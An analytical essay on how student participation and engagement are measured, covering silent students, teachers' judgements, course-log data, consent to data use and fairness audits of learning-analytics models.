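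The interviews also showed that students often thought they participated less than their instructors remembered. Labels based on an instructor's memory may overstate or understate a student's participation compared with a count.

In one survey that Severe and colleagues review, more than half of the respondents said they never ask or answer questions in large science classes. Across two of the surveys they review, most students felt uncomfortable speaking, women more than men, usually because they feared judgement or lacked confidence with the material. Teachers commonly use random calling and participation quotas to get more students to talk, but Severe's interviewees said that both generally made them less willing to speak.

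Students sometimes stay silent on purpose. Katherine Schultz, an education scholar, argues in *Rethinking Classroom Participation* (2009) that teachers should treat silence as a form of participation and try to interpret it. *Kathy Schultz*, Brandeis University's report of a talk she gave to teachers, mentions students who are silent because they are reflecting, resisting, or waiting for a reason to speak. A student who refuses to answer a question because it seems unfair may still be following the lesson closely.

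Gourlay, in *'Student engagement' and the tyranny of participation*, extends the argument from the classroom to how universities talk about engagement in general. She writes that they accept activity as engagement when it is "communicative, recordable, public, observable and often communal", which makes silent listening and thinking look like passivity. She was writing about policy and teaching fashion, but "recordable" also describes participation signals. Glessmer (2026), in *Currently reading Gourlay (2015) on “‘Student engagement’ and the tyranny of participation”*, gives examples of unseen study, such as reading on a phone on the bus or annotating a printout. She also recalls her schoolteachers telling her that they knew she had the answers but still wanted her to raise her hand, which she thought was a waste of energy.

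Schultz and Gourlay make arguments about what ought to count as participation, but neither offers a way to measure how much silence is thoughtful. If all silence is participation, the word no longer separates students who are listening from those who aren't. Gourlay accepts that complete disengagement is a problem. O'Connor and colleagues (2017) took the more workable position that silent students may be engaged or disengaged, and somebody has to find out which. Researchers have begun to do this by studying listening in its own right. *Vocal Participation and Attentive Listening in Teacher-Led Classroom Discussions* (Asterhan, Yosef and colleagues, 2025) separates spoken contributions from attentive listening and examines how both relate to motivation and earlier achievement. Others list outward signs of silent participation, such as taking notes, nodding and turning to follow the speaker.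 Those signs would be easier to collect than thoughts, but they are still signals, and could miss students who listen best while looking out of the window.

### Culture and second languages

University teachers have long described East Asian students as passive, which Gourlay cites as a case of treating a quiet way of studying as a disorder. The description is flawed because it assumes that these students want to be silent and that they are all alike. William Littlewood tested both assumptions in *Do Asian Students Really Want to Listen and Obey?* (2000), a survey of students in eight Asian and three European countries. Attitudes to learning differed less between the two continents than between individuals in the same country, and the Asian students did not, on the whole, want a teacher to hand them the facts. However, the survey measured attitudes, not classroom behaviour, and students who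 would like to explore ideas aloud may still say nothing in a class that gives them little chance to speak.

Silent Asian pupils are also stereotyped in a flattering way, as all listening intently. Inagaki and colleagues observed 298 Japanese fourth and fifth graders in 1998 as they discussed a mathematics problem, and those who had spoken did no better on the later test than those who hadn't. The researchers credited Japanese norms of careful listening, which may be right, but they had not measured how engaged the children were. O'Connor and colleagues also found that vocal and silent pupils did equally well in a class of 44 sixth graders, and explained this by the pupils' long training in active listening, without invoking nationality. Quiet classrooms also exist outside Asia. Czech schools, for example, traditionally expect pupils to pay attention in silence and answer briefly when asked.

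Language is a more concrete reason for silence than culture. Robert Coplan, a psychologist who studies shyness, told Education Week (2012) that when a child doesn't answer at once in a review lesson of rapid questions, the teacher has no time to wait, moves on, and may half-consciously conclude that the child is less intelligent or hasn't done the homework. He was talking about shy children, but a student who has to understand the question and compose a reply in a second language would presumably meet the same difficulty, however well they knew the subject. Respecting that student's silence has drawbacks too, because people learn a language partly by speaking it, and English learners whom nobody draws into discussion can lose practice and standing among their classmates.

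### Reading without posting

People who read an online discussion without posting are called lurkers. For *Learning or Lurking?* (2002), Michael Beaudoin asked students who were inactive in an online course's discussions what they were doing. They reported spending a good deal of time on the course, some of it logged on, and felt that they were learning. But in his preliminary comparison of grades, highly visible students had a better average than those who never posted. In Vanessa Dennen's *Pedagogical Lurking* (2008), students who read other people's messages tended to think they had learned from the discussion, while those who concentrated on posting, or posted only because the course required it, had a lower opinion of it.

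The grade difference doesn't show whether posting helps people learn. Confident students may post more because they already understand, and in a course that awards marks for posting, lurkers automatically lose marks. Dennen's result is about what students believed they had learned, which may not match what they could do in an exam. Reading is easier to detect online than listening is in a classroom, because opening a message leaves a record. The Moodle plugin would give a lurker some credit for reading, unlike a system that counts only contributions.

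### Whether talkative students learn more

Talk often correlates with achievement, which is the case for counting it. Webb, Ing and colleagues recorded 111 children aged 8 to 10 in mathematics lessons, and those who more often developed and explained their own ideas did better on standardised tests. Larrain and colleagues followed 187 pupils through science discussions. In classes where the teaching supported argument, pupils who formulated counter-arguments had learned more by the time of a delayed test. The number of counter-arguments a pupil heard made no difference, which is the most direct evidence here that listening is not always a substitute for talking. MESHGuides' *Classroom Dialogue and Learning* describes a study by Howe and colleagues of about 1,800 primary pupils in 72 English classrooms. High participation correlated with higher national test scores where pupils also built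 on and challenged one another's ideas.

Other large studies are less favourable. Using data from 745 teachers and 18,844 students, *Explorations of Classroom Talk and Links to Reading Achievement* found that teachers' explanations and questions seemed to improve reading, whereas student talk did not. The paper suggests that the quality of student talk may matter more than its quantity. If so, a participation signal is poorly suited to detecting the benefit, since turns and minutes are the easiest things to record.

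Sedova and Sedlacek (2023), in *How vocal and silent forms of participation in combination*, measured talk, engagement and achievement in the same 639 Czech ninth graders, from 32 classes, which makes their study the most relevant here to an engagement classifier. An observer with a tablet timed each pupil's contributions to whole-class discussion in two language lessons. The pupils answered yes or no to statements such as "I put effort into learning", and the Czech School Inspectorate tested their reading.

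Talk time was only weakly related to reading scores (a correlation of 0.18) and hardly related to self-reported engagement (0.09). If talk time and reading scores both followed bell curves, a correlation of 0.18 would put about 56% of the quieter half of pupils in the weaker half of readers, compared with 50% by chance. The correlation with engagement is lower than one might expect, given that the questionnaire included statements about asking and answering questions in class. But two lessons are a short sample of anyone's talk, and the resulting noise would pull both correlations towards zero.

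The researchers then sorted 526 of the pupils into five profiles.

| Profile | Pupils | Talk per lesson | Self-reported engagement | Reading score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Eager | 18 | 118 seconds | 6.7 | 53% |
| Chatty | 45 | 63 seconds | 3.8 | 46% |
| Diligent | 150 | 20 seconds | 7.3 | 43% |
| Aloof | 216 | 9 seconds | 5.2 | 44% |
| Disconnected | 97 | 10 seconds | 1.4 | 41% |

If a school flagged every pupil outside the two talkative profiles, it would flag 150 of the 168 pupils in the two highly engaged profiles, eager and diligent, a false flag rate of 89%. Of the 63 pupils it did not flag, 45 would be chatty pupils who reported fairly low engagement. No school is known to use so crude a rule, and pupils' own reports are an imperfect measure of engagement. The researchers also chose five profiles partly for convenience, because the statistically better solutions contained groups too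 small to analyse. The example shows how badly talk time alone could perform in classrooms like these. Neither it nor the other observations and interviews can give the error rate of a real classifier, because none of the researchers ran one on the students they studied.

Sedova and Sedlacek regard engaged but silent pupils as being at risk and want teachers to help them speak up, because this group, the "diligent" pupils, came fourth of five in reading. The ranking is weaker evidence than it appears, since only the difference between the eager and the disconnected pupils was statistically significant. The diligent pupils were about three percentage points behind the chatty ones and one behind the aloof. The study also measured everything within a few months, so it cannot show whether talking improves reading or good readers have more to say.

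Even so, the 97 disconnected pupils deserve attention, because they spoke little, reported little engagement and had the lowest average score. A teacher who had read only the research that favours silence might leave them alone. Flagging quiet pupils would identify nearly all of the 97, but it would also flag several times as many other pupils.

### Teachers' judgements as labels

Experiments with invented pupils suggest that replacing counts of talk with teachers' judgments can bring back the same bias against quiet students. Coplan, Hughes and colleagues (2011), in *Is Silence Golden*, gave 275 elementary school teachers short descriptions of a quiet child, a very talkative child and a typical one. The teachers believed that the quiet child was less intelligent than the talkative one and would do worse academically. According to Lao, Akseer and colleagues, in *Self-Identified Childhood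 Shyness*, teachers who were not shy themselves rated the quiet child as significantly less intelligent, while shy teachers did not, so a student's label could depend on which teacher supplied it.

Deng, Trainin and colleagues (2017), in *Elementary preservice teachers' attitudes and pedagogical strategies*, repeated the experiment with 354 trainee teachers at one American university. The trainees felt warmest towards the shy child but expected less academic success from him than from the typical child. It is unclear whether they also ranked him below the talkative child, because the paper reports two different averages for the shy child, 3.09 and 3.55 on a five-point scale, against about 3.6 for the talkative one. One of the two questions behind the score asked whether the child had good language skills, and the shy boy was likely to do badly on it because the description showed him whispering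 and avoiding discussion. Trainees at the end of the programme felt warmer and more capable than beginners, but their academic expectations were no different.

Teachers rating an invented child have no exam results and little to go on except the behaviour described, so studies of real pupils provide a better test. Hughes and Coplan (2010), in *Exploring Processes Linking Shyness and Academic Achievement in Childhood*, studied 125 Canadian children aged 9 to 13. Shyer children received lower achievement ratings from their teachers, but shyness was unrelated to their scores on standardised reading and mathematics tests. The teachers' ratings of how much each child took part and stayed on task accounted for some of the gap in achievement ratings. Teachers may have mistaken silence for weakness, or they may have correctly judged oral work and daily assignments that the tests left out. The study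 doesn't show which, but in either case a model trained on the teachers' ratings would learn to score shy children lower than a model trained on the tests would.

Teachers don't always think poorly of quiet pupils. In *Exploring Peruvian elementary school teachers' beliefs*, Ramos-Diaz, Guevara-Cordero and colleagues (2025) found that 319 teachers in Lima had generally positive attitudes towards shy children and recognised that they face academic and social difficulties. In a student project at the University of Manchester, nine British primary teachers described quiet pupils as conscientious "golden children", and the interviews suggested that these pupils' struggles often go unnoticed because they are so compliant. Nine interviews can't establish how common this is, but they suggest that a model trained on teachers' judgements could err in either direction, depending on what the teachers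 were asked to judge. Ratings of ability may make the model flag quiet pupils too readily, while records of which pupils worried their teachers may give it too few examples of quiet pupils in trouble.

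## Studies of what course log data measure, and for whom

Course logs avoid one weakness of teachers' ratings, since a website records a shy student's clicks the same way as anyone else's. It is less clear what the clicks measure. *Unpacking student engagement in higher education learning analytics* (Bergdahl, Bond and colleagues, 2024), a systematic review, calls engagement complex and "subject to diverse interpretations". Researchers sometimes use different records for different parts of engagement. *The two-way mirror of learning analytics* (Tshidi, 2025) links logins and page views to behavioural engagement, time on problem-solving tasks to cognitive engagement, forum posts to social engagement, and the sentiment of discussions to emotional engagement.

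In practice, different log measures may overlap. Tshidi examined measures such as page views, punctual submissions and forum participation for 690 student teachers at a South African university, and found that a single underlying factor accounted for 49% of the variation. Because all these measures count online activity, they could be correlated without capturing engagement. Researchers need a measure from outside the log to check whether they do capture it.

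### Clicks and self-reported engagement

One way to find out what log data measure is to ask the students. Winter, Mordel and colleagues (2024), in *Behavioral trace data in an online learning environment*, followed 764 student teachers from two German universities through a Moodle course on teaching with digital media. The course had five lessons, which students worked through in their own time. The researchers compared lessons 2 and 5, which each had three texts, three short videos and a ten-question quiz. After each lesson, students rated their effort, attention and interest in the content on a four-point scale.

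The researchers calculated 16 indicators from the logs, all used or suggested in earlier studies. Some counted visits to content pages, the calendar or the exercise instructions. Others showed whether a student had retaken the quiz, written a virtual note or finished the lesson within three days. The researchers also counted short and long breaks and measured how far ahead of the deadline each student started.

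No single indicator correlated above 0.2 with any of the three ratings. Visits to content pages, which resemble the page views that universities commonly count, had correlations between −0.06 and 0.01. Students who went back to the texts, videos or notepad more often during the quiz reported slightly lower effort and attention, although a teacher might take this behaviour for diligence.

Winter and colleagues then looked for the combination of up to nine indicators that best predicted each rating. The table shows the share of the variance in students' ratings that the models explained, from 0% if the indicators were no help to 100% if they predicted every rating exactly.

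| | Lesson 2 model on lesson 2 | Lesson 2 model on lesson 5 | New model fitted to lesson 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Effort | 6% | 7% | 13% |
| Attention | 5% | 4% | 8% |
| Content interest | 4% | 6% | 10% |

Even the best of these models would be a poor guide to individual students. If predicted and reported effort both followed bell curves, a model explaining 13% of the variance would predict below-average effort for about 62% of the students who reported below-average effort. A model explaining 4% would do so for about 56%, and chance alone would give 50%.

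The 13% is probably an overestimate, because the researchers chose the indicators and tested them on the same answers. With 406 students in lesson 5, nine purely random indicators would explain about 2% of the variance on average, and more if they were the best nine from a larger set. The lesson 2 model explained 4% to 7% of the variance in lesson 5. That was a somewhat harder test, but about nine in ten of those students had also supplied data for lesson 2.

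The study probably also understated how informative the logs are, because the researchers removed students who did not meet the requirements for passing the course, which included taking the quizzes and completing the questionnaires. Logs can easily identify students who have stopped logging in, but few of them remained in the data. The weak results therefore concern differences in engagement among students who continued with the course.

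### Whether self-report is a fair yardstick

Students may misjudge their own engagement or describe it too favourably. In the German course, the average effort rating was 3.47 out of 4, so many ratings were near the top of the scale, with little room to differ. Severe's interviews with American undergraduates also suggested that students often recall less participation than their instructors do.

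Inconsistent answers explain little of the weak result. Each set of questions had a reliability of 0.84 on Cronbach's alpha, a measure of how closely answers to related questions agree, with a maximum of 1. The usual correction for unreliability divides the explained variance by this number, which would raise the best result only from 13% to about 15%. It doesn't correct for students who rate themselves generously on every question, because their answers are consistent.

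Students' own reports are still a better source than log data on attention and interest, which may leave no trace in a log. The result for effort is harder to dismiss, because effort is the rating closest to what activity counts are supposed to measure. The weak correlation means that a university can't use clicks as a substitute for asking students, though it doesn't show which of the two imperfect measures is at fault.

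### Why predicting grades is not enough

Log data do better at predicting grades. *Learning analytics to uncover inequality in behavioural engagement and academic attainment* (Nguyen, Rienties and Richardson, 2019) cites a 2015 study of 922 undergraduates by Tempelaar, Rienties and Giesbers, in which records of online behaviour explained up to 39% to 51% of the variance in academic performance. By the same bell-curve calculation, such models would correctly place 71% to 75% of the students in the lower-performing half, which would be useful for an at-risk model.

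Results may be weaker in other courses. Johnston and colleagues cite earlier work in which similar indicators explained very different amounts of variance across courses. In *Applications of learning analytics in the study of academic performance*, García-García, Gómez-Núñez and Molla-Esparza (2026) examined 19 systematic reviews and rated their methodological quality as critically low. The reviews rarely reported how well individual factors predicted performance, and their measures varied too much to support firm conclusions.

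A signal can also predict grades without measuring engagement. Earlier qualifications don't measure engagement, but in Nguyen and colleagues' data, students who already had a postgraduate qualification had 3.6 times the odds of an excellent grade compared with students whose qualifications were below A level, the usual UK university entrance exams. Logs may predict grades in a similar way, for example because students who already know the subject finish more practice quizzes. Some courses also give marks for taking part. In two of the three statistics courses that Johnston and colleagues studied, students earned 10% or 15% of the grade by submitting weekly problem sheets. If students submit these through Moodle, the log and the grade partly record the same act.

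A standard result about correlations shows how little a link with grades can establish. If a signal S has a correlation r_SG with grades, and grades have a correlation r_GE with engagement, then the signal's correlation with engagement must lie within these limits:

r_SG × r_GE ± √((1 − r_SG²)(1 − r_GE²)).

If a participation signal has a correlation of 0.7 with grades, and grades have a correlation of 0.5 with engagement, the signal's correlation with engagement could be anywhere from −0.27 to 0.97. Most of that range is positive, so the link with grades is some evidence that the signal tracks engagement, but only a separate measure of engagement can narrow the range.

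### How researchers calculate time on a course site

A course site normally records only when a student clicks, so time online, which many systems treat as a sign of effort, has to be estimated. Nguyen and colleagues studied the Open University, a British distance-learning institution with an open entry policy. They defined time as the gap between one click and the next, and added up the gaps for each student in each module. Because a long gap may mean that the student has left the computer, they capped unusually high values at a limit based on the spread of times in that module.

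Suppose a student opens a page at 7:00 pm and another at 7:10, reads a printed chapter until 9:10, then opens a third page and studies it until 9:30. A system that measures study time by the gaps between clicks counts 130 minutes and misses the last 20, because no click follows them. If it limits each gap to 30 minutes (an invented figure), it counts only 40 minutes. A student who clicked at the same times but left the second page open while cooking dinner would get the same total. One who downloaded everything in three minutes and studied offline until midnight would get three minutes.

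Johnston and colleagues treated such gaps differently, ending a study session after 7 to 28 minutes of inactivity, depending on the course. Under their rule, the student with the printed chapter would have had two study sessions that evening. They found that the exact limit made little difference to their later calculations, but the rule still leaves offline work uncounted.

The amount of unrecorded study could be very large. Most Open University modules are worth 30 or 60 credits, and UK universities conventionally plan ten hours of study per credit, so these modules should take 300 or 600 hours. (Nguyen and colleagues give one hour per credit, but at that rate a full-time year of 120 credits would take about three weeks.) Students who passed without an excellent grade logged an average of 50.5 hours, between a twelfth and a sixth of the planned workload. They may have studied less than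 planned, but reading books and writing assignments away from the site probably account for much of the difference. Logged hours can also be too high. One student logged 2,898 hours in a single module, nearly eight hours a day for a year.

### Ethnicity, time and attainment at the Open University

Nguyen and colleagues used these times to study the attainment gap between white students and Black and minority ethnic students in the UK. Their data covered 149,672 students in 401 modules in 2017–18. White students logged an average of 47.4 hours per module, compared with 43.7 to 46.6 hours for the Asian, Black, mixed and other groups. Among students with the same outcome, however, white students logged fewer hours than the other groups.

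| | Logged time at the same outcome, compared with white students | Odds of passing | Odds of an excellent grade |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asian | 4% more | 0.75 | 0.52 |
| Black | 12% more | 0.40 | 0.21 |
| Mixed | 6% more | 0.69 | 0.69 |
| Other | 9% more | 0.56 | 0.54 |

The odds in the table are relative to white students, whose odds are set at 1. They allow for age, gender, occupation, earlier qualifications, type of module and logged time. The odds of passing cover only students who completed the module, and the odds of an excellent grade cover only those who passed. Odds are easy to misread as probabilities. Of the students who passed, 37% got an excellent grade. If a comparison group had that rate, a group with relative odds of 0.21 would have a rate of about 11%.

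The reversal happens because students who failed logged much less time, and a larger share of minority students failed. Suppose in one group 90% of students pass after logging 50 hours each and 10% fail after logging 20. In a second group, 75% pass and 25% fail, but each student logs 8% more time than students in the first group with the same result. The second group's average is still lower, at 45.9 hours compared with 47.

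The researchers interpret this to mean that minority students had to put in more effort to achieve the same results. They also acknowledge that extra time can reflect confusion, and suggest unfamiliar material, unequal access to technology or hidden bias in teaching and assessment as possible causes. Part of the difference may come from comparing students with the same results. If some barrier lowers Black students' grades, those who still pass are likely to have more of whatever helps students pass, including study time. The result therefore doesn't show that Black students in general spent longer on the site.

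Nguyen and colleagues conclude that differences in engagement cannot explain the attainment gap, because the gap remained after they allowed for logged time. This is convincing if engagement means time on the course site, but less certain for engagement as a whole. Twelve per cent of 50 hours is six hours, and a small difference in the hundreds of hours of study that the site may not have recorded could cancel or double that.

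### What follows for a system that rewards time

An engagement classifier that flagged everyone below a fixed number of hours would probably flag these ethnic groups at fairly similar rates. Their average times in the study differed by less than four hours, while times within each group typically varied by more than 50.

An at-risk model that relied on hours would be more likely to miss struggling minority students. The researchers' statistical model assumes the same percentage difference in time at every outcome, so among students who go on to fail, Black students would log about 12% more time than white students. A larger share of the Black students would therefore exceed any fixed cutoff and not be offered help. The effect would probably be modest, because failing students' times vary so widely.

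Setting a limit 12% higher for Black students in response would be a mistake. The 12% figure compares students with equal outcomes, but measurement invariance concerns students with equal engagement, and the researchers did not measure engagement separately. The study also doesn't show that spending more time on the site would raise anyone's grade.

Age and gender made a larger difference to logged time than ethnicity did. Among students with the same outcome, those under 25 logged about 26% less time than those aged roughly 36 to 45, those aged 56 and over logged about 39% more, and women logged about 14% less than men (percentages converted from the study's logarithmic scale). If these differences combine as the model assumes, a woman under 25 would log less than half the hours of an otherwise similar man over 55 with the same result. The study can't show whether the younger students were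 more efficient, worked offline more or clicked faster, but a single threshold for logged time would wrongly flag more of the younger students who were doing well.

Differences between modules also accounted for a quarter to two-fifths of the variation in time, depending on which other factors the researchers included. A university that applied one limit to all its courses would partly be measuring how much material each course puts online.

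### Students who leave few records

Elva Retnawati, a PhD student at Huazhong University of Science and Technology in China, recently criticised universities' reliance on participation data in the journal *Studies in Higher Education*. According to Times Higher Education's *Tracking student engagement data ‘complex and contested’* (2026), she calls such data an "elastic" concept that researchers rarely define consistently. The data overlook offline study, peer learning and reflection. Students may also appear inactive because of limited digital access, timetable clashes, poor mental health or resistance to being monitored, while others click only to look involved. A system could misjudge these students, but estimating how many there are requires other evidence.

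In the Open University data, students unable to work because of long-term illness or disability logged about 22% less time than students in full-time work. Unemployed students logged 17% less, and those looking after a home or family 8% less. Retired students logged about 36% more, and part-time workers logged almost the same amount as full-time workers. Having a job therefore doesn't seem to be the main reason for low activity, although the study did not record how many hours people worked or how much care they provided.

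Among students with the same outcome, the differences in logged hours for illness and for home or family duties almost disappeared. Low hours in these groups tended to accompany failure or withdrawal, so a flag might correctly identify a student who needed support. But low hours don't show that the student lacked interest, because illness or a sick child could produce the same record. Part of the shortfall also comes from the counting method. The researchers stopped counting time when a student left the module, so students who left early had fewer weeks in which to log any.

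Evidence on devices and internet connections is thinner. Tshidi describes how South African students from rural and under-resourced areas struggled during the COVID-19 lockdowns with poor connections, a lack of devices and unsuitable places to study. Reliable counts of how often such problems make an engaged student look inactive are hard to find. Logs could understate or overstate engagement. A student with an expensive or unreliable connection might download a week's material at once and record only a few minutes of activity. Another might have to log in again every time the connection dropped, and look unusually keen. If two students shared a laptop and stayed logged in to one account, the log would show all their activity under one name and none under the other.

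### Unequal consent to data use

Students can also be missing from the data because they have not agreed to its use. For *Disparities in Students' Propensity to Consent to Learning Analytics*, Li, Sun and colleagues (2021) emailed 4,000 University of Michigan students to ask whether they would hypothetically let their data be used. Of the 272 who replied, 197 said yes. White students were about twice as likely to reply as Black students, and women were more likely to reply than men.

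The effect on a dataset depends on how a university treats students who don't answer. The last two columns of the table show the replies under two possible rules.

| | Emailed | Replied | Included if the student must say yes | Included unless the student says no |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| White | 1,108 | 8.8% | 6.4% | 97.6% |
| Asian | 1,104 | 6.5% | 5.2% | 98.6% |
| Hispanic | 1,104 | 6.7% | 4.7% | 98.0% |
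| Black | 684 | 4.1% | 2.5% | 98.4% |

White students are about two and a half times as likely as Black students to be in the data if the university requires students to opt in, but the groups are almost equally represented if it includes everyone who hasn't refused. Including students by default has an ethical weakness, since many of them may never have read the email.

The University of Michigan School of Information's news release about the study, *Women, Black students may opt out of sharing learning data* (2021), has a somewhat misleading title. Women replied more often than men, and among those who replied, the researchers found no significant difference in consent between groups. But only 28 Black students replied (17 consented), so the study could easily have missed a real difference.

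The wording of the request may also matter. Among students who replied, 78% consented when the email invited them to opt in and 67% when it invited them to opt out. Li and colleagues report that this difference was not statistically significant (p = 0.39), but a standard test on their published counts gives p ≈ 0.04, so 0.39 may be a typo.

In a follow-up survey, students were more likely to consent if they trusted the university more or felt comfortable with instructors using their data. Black students reported less trust on average, but only ten of them completed the survey and the difference could be due to chance (p = 0.10). *A decade later*, a study of 369 participants presented in April 2026, found that people were still reluctant to share personal data, especially for emotion detection and gaze tracking. They viewed predictive systems, which include at-risk models, less favourably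 than systems that described their learning or recommended what to do next.

Florian Schaub, one of the Michigan researchers, argues in the news release that universities should still give students a choice, but that developers need to adjust their models carefully for missing students. One common adjustment gives more weight to students from under-represented groups. This can restore the proportions, but it assumes that students who consented resemble those who didn't. In the Michigan sample, 17 people would have to represent all 684 Black students.

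## Fairness audits of models built on log data

To audit a model for fairness, a researcher needs to know what it predicted for each student, what turned out to be true, and which group the student belongs to. In a 2023 review published by the OECD, Baker, Hawn and Lee describe the task as a relatively straightforward matter of obtaining data on students' identities and checking how well the model performs for each group, but a careful audit has a few more steps.

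1. The researcher sets aside students whom the developers did not use to train the model.
2. The model gives each of these students a score or a flag.
3. The researcher compares the predictions with the labels, separately for each group.
4. A statistical test shows whether chance could have produced a difference as large as the one observed.
5. The researcher works out what the difference would mean for students.

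The last step depends on which type of error differs between groups. Suppose 100 urban and 100 rural students need help, and a model flags 70 of the urban students and 50 of the rural ones. Then 20 more rural than urban students would go without help. If the model instead flagged 100 students in each group, and 70 of the urban flags and 50 of the rural flags were correct, 20 more rural than urban students would get help they didn't need. Baker and colleagues regard unneeded help as a waste of the students' time at best.

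Many audits measure accuracy by the area under the ROC curve, or AUC. For an at-risk model, this is the probability that a randomly chosen student who needs help has a higher score than a randomly chosen student who doesn't. An AUC of 1 is perfect, and 0.5 is no better than chance. Like ABROCA, AUC can fail to show a difference in false flag rates between groups.

### Urban and rural pupils, and online courses

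An early audit by Ocumpaugh and colleagues in 2014 tested whether detectors of pupils' emotions would work in places other than those where the training data was collected. The detectors used activity on an online learning platform to infer whether a pupil was bored, frustrated, confused or engaged. Baker and colleagues report that detectors trained on urban pupils were less accurate for rural pupils than for urban pupils outside the training data, and the reverse was true of detectors trained on rural pupils. Detectors trained on urban, suburban and rural pupils together worked less well for all three groups than detectors trained on one group at a time.

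This would happen if the same clicks went with different states of mind in different places, though differences in schools or teaching could also cause it. However, a 2015 study by Samei and colleagues, also in the review, found no difference between urban and rural settings in models of classroom discourse.

Gardner and colleagues worked on a much larger scale, rebuilding five dropout models from earlier research and applying them to 44 online courses. There were about 3.1 million learners in the training data and 1.1 million in the test data. The models used the first three weeks of activity to predict whether a learner would last until the final week. The table shows averages across courses, with ABROCA calculated between men and women.

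| Model | AUC | ABROCA |
|---|---|---|
| Naive Bayes | 0.56 | 0.018 |
| Classification tree | 0.72 | 0.028 |
| Support vector machine | 0.69 | 0.031 |
| Neural network (LSTM) | 0.65 | 0.035 |
| Logistic regression | 0.67 | 0.035 |

The naive Bayes model had the smallest gap between men and women, but its dropout predictions were barely better than chance, and random predictions are equally poor for both groups. The classification tree is a better example of a fair model because it was also the most accurate of the five. Across courses and models, accuracy and ABROCA were almost unrelated (a correlation of 0.03), so Gardner and colleagues found no sign that developers had to sacrifice accuracy to treat men and women more equally.

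The gaps were larger in courses where men greatly outnumbered women and in those where men made up less than about 45% of learners. They also varied a lot between courses, so a university can't assume a model is fair in one course because it was fair in another. ABROCA doesn't measure the direction of a gap, so these averages don't show whether the models worked worse for men or for women.

### Emotion detectors in a mathematics tutor

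Auditors usually choose groups from official records. Nasiar, Belitz and colleagues (2025), in *Investigating Algorithmic Bias in Affect Detectors with Constructed Categories of Student Identity*, drew them from students' descriptions of themselves. The participants were middle school students in a small city in the northeastern United States with a large immigrant population, who used the mathematics software MATHia in ordinary lessons. The students answered the question "Who am I?" twenty times, and the researchers sorted the answers into categories. Some matched census categories, such as gender and nationality. Others described the student as a learner ("good at math") or how the student gets along with others ("kind").

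Trained observers in the classroom recorded whether each student looked bored, confused, frustrated, delighted or concentrating. The researchers matched each observation to what the student was doing in MATHia, mainly in the preceding 20 seconds, using 157 measures such as errors, attempts and changes in hint level. They then trained one detector for each state except delight, which observers recorded only twice. The detectors had overall AUCs of 0.65 to 0.74, similar to those of earlier detectors of this kind.

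The final analysis covered the 95 students who had been observed and had also answered questions about themselves. Nasiar and colleagues tested only groups of at least ten students and treated a difference of 0.1 in AUC as a sign of possible bias. The table gives the AUCs for some of the groups.

| How students described themselves | Boredom | Confusion | Concentration | Frustration |
|---|---|---|---|---|
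| Boy | 0.58 | 0.72 | 0.63 | 0.71 |
| Girl | 0.64 | 0.62 | 0.60 | 0.64 |
| West African | 0.63 | 0.55 | 0.65 | 0.79 |
| Another race or nationality | 0.61 | 0.66 | 0.60 | 0.76 |
| Good student | 0.56 | 0.64 | 0.62 | 0.74 |
| Poor student, or dislikes school | 0.67 | 0.70 | 0.72 | 0.94 |
| Kind, nice or respectful | 0.70 | 0.78 | 0.63 | 0.56 |
| No mention of how they treat others | 0.70 | 0.58 | 0.67 | 0.75 |

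For West African students, the confusion detector was only slightly better than chance. If MATHia used it to decide who should get an explanation, these students would benefit little. But the frustration detector worked at least as well for them as for other students. No group in the table had the least accurate detector for every emotion.

The sample is too small to establish most of these differences. The paper reports 591 observations in total, but its counts for the separate states add up to 830, or about five for each student observed. At that rate, the 18 students who called themselves West African would account for about 92 observations, including about 12 of confusion. A standard formula gives a margin of error of about 0.18 on either side of the AUC for confusion in this group, so the true figure could easily be as low as 0.37 or as high as 0.73. Even this range is too narrow, because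 the formula treats repeated observations of one student as independent. The AUC of 0.94 for frustration is less reliable still, because it comes from ten students who, at the average rate, would have looked frustrated only two or three times in total.

Nasiar and colleagues made 112 comparisons, counting both AUC and a second accuracy measure, and 23 of them reached the 0.1 threshold. Thirteen of the 23 involved how students saw themselves as learners, and the researchers conclude that such identities may matter more than the demographic categories auditors usually test. They may be right, but two of the groups in this category had only ten students each, and chance produces the largest differences in small groups. The researchers say that the differences are not definitive evidence of bias and should guide the choice of groups to study in larger samples.

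They also calculated MADD, which stayed below their limit of 1 in every comparison. That limit is lenient, since the system in the invented class of 1,000 would have passed with a MADD of about 0.88, despite its very unequal false flag rates.

### Unequal groups and unusual behaviour

People often attribute unfair predictions to a shortage of data on minority students. Cock, Saltini and colleagues, in *Investigation of behavioral Differences*, tested this explanation in two learning environments where one group greatly outnumbered the other. In Beer's Law, vocational students in two language regions of a European country used a simulation of how a solution absorbs light to rank four set-ups. In the game TugLet, middle school pupils in two countries worked out the strength of characters in a tug-of-war. For each environment, a small neural network used a student's sequence of actions to predict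 whether they needed help. The labels came from the ranking task in Beer's Law and from a test after the game in TugLet.

| | Beer's Law | TugLet |
|---|---|---|
| Students in larger and smaller group | 178 and 76 | 1,278 and 468 |
| Share needing help in larger and smaller group | 54% and 62% | 74% and 52% |
| AUC | Similar | Nearly equal |
| False flag rate | Similar | Higher in the larger group |
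| Miss rate | Similar | Higher in the smaller group |

Both datasets were lopsided, but only the TugLet model had clearly different error rates. The paper is inconsistent about which country the model favoured. One sentence names the larger group, but the discussion names the smaller one, from the country with the more advanced economy. The smaller group did have a lower false flag rate and a much higher F1 score, which combines how many relevant cases a model finds with how often its flags are correct. F1 is a poor guide here because it depends on how common the predicted outcome is, and the two countries differed widely in how many pupils needed help.

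Neither country had lower rates of both kinds of error. Pupils who understood the game were more likely to be flagged unnecessarily in the larger group, while pupils who needed help were more likely to go unflagged in the smaller group. If a flag brought good tutoring, the struggling pupils in the smaller group would have more reason to complain than the pupils flagged unnecessarily in the larger one.

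Cock and colleagues argue that the cause was behaviour, not the number of pupils. They searched for action sequences that were significantly more common in one country than in the other among pupils with the same level of understanding. In TugLet, the smaller group had 13 such sequences and the larger group had none. In a late layer of the TugLet network, 15 of the 16 outputs differed between the countries for pupils with the same understanding, but none separated pupils in the larger group who understood the game from those who didn't. In the Beer's Law network, far fewer outputs differed between the language regions. The researchers use the term "signal bias" for a model's tendency to concentrate on the group with the most distinctive behaviour, whatever its size. They suggest rebalancing training data by behaviour instead of by nationality.

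The evidence for this explanation is mixed. In Beer's Law, the smaller language region had 12 distinctive sequences and the larger region had one, almost the same imbalance as in TugLet, yet the model's error rates were similar for both regions. Cock and colleagues say other differences in the Beer's Law data could have offset this imbalance. The TugLet model also ranked pupils about equally well in both countries, so it can't have lost all the information about pupils' understanding in the larger country.

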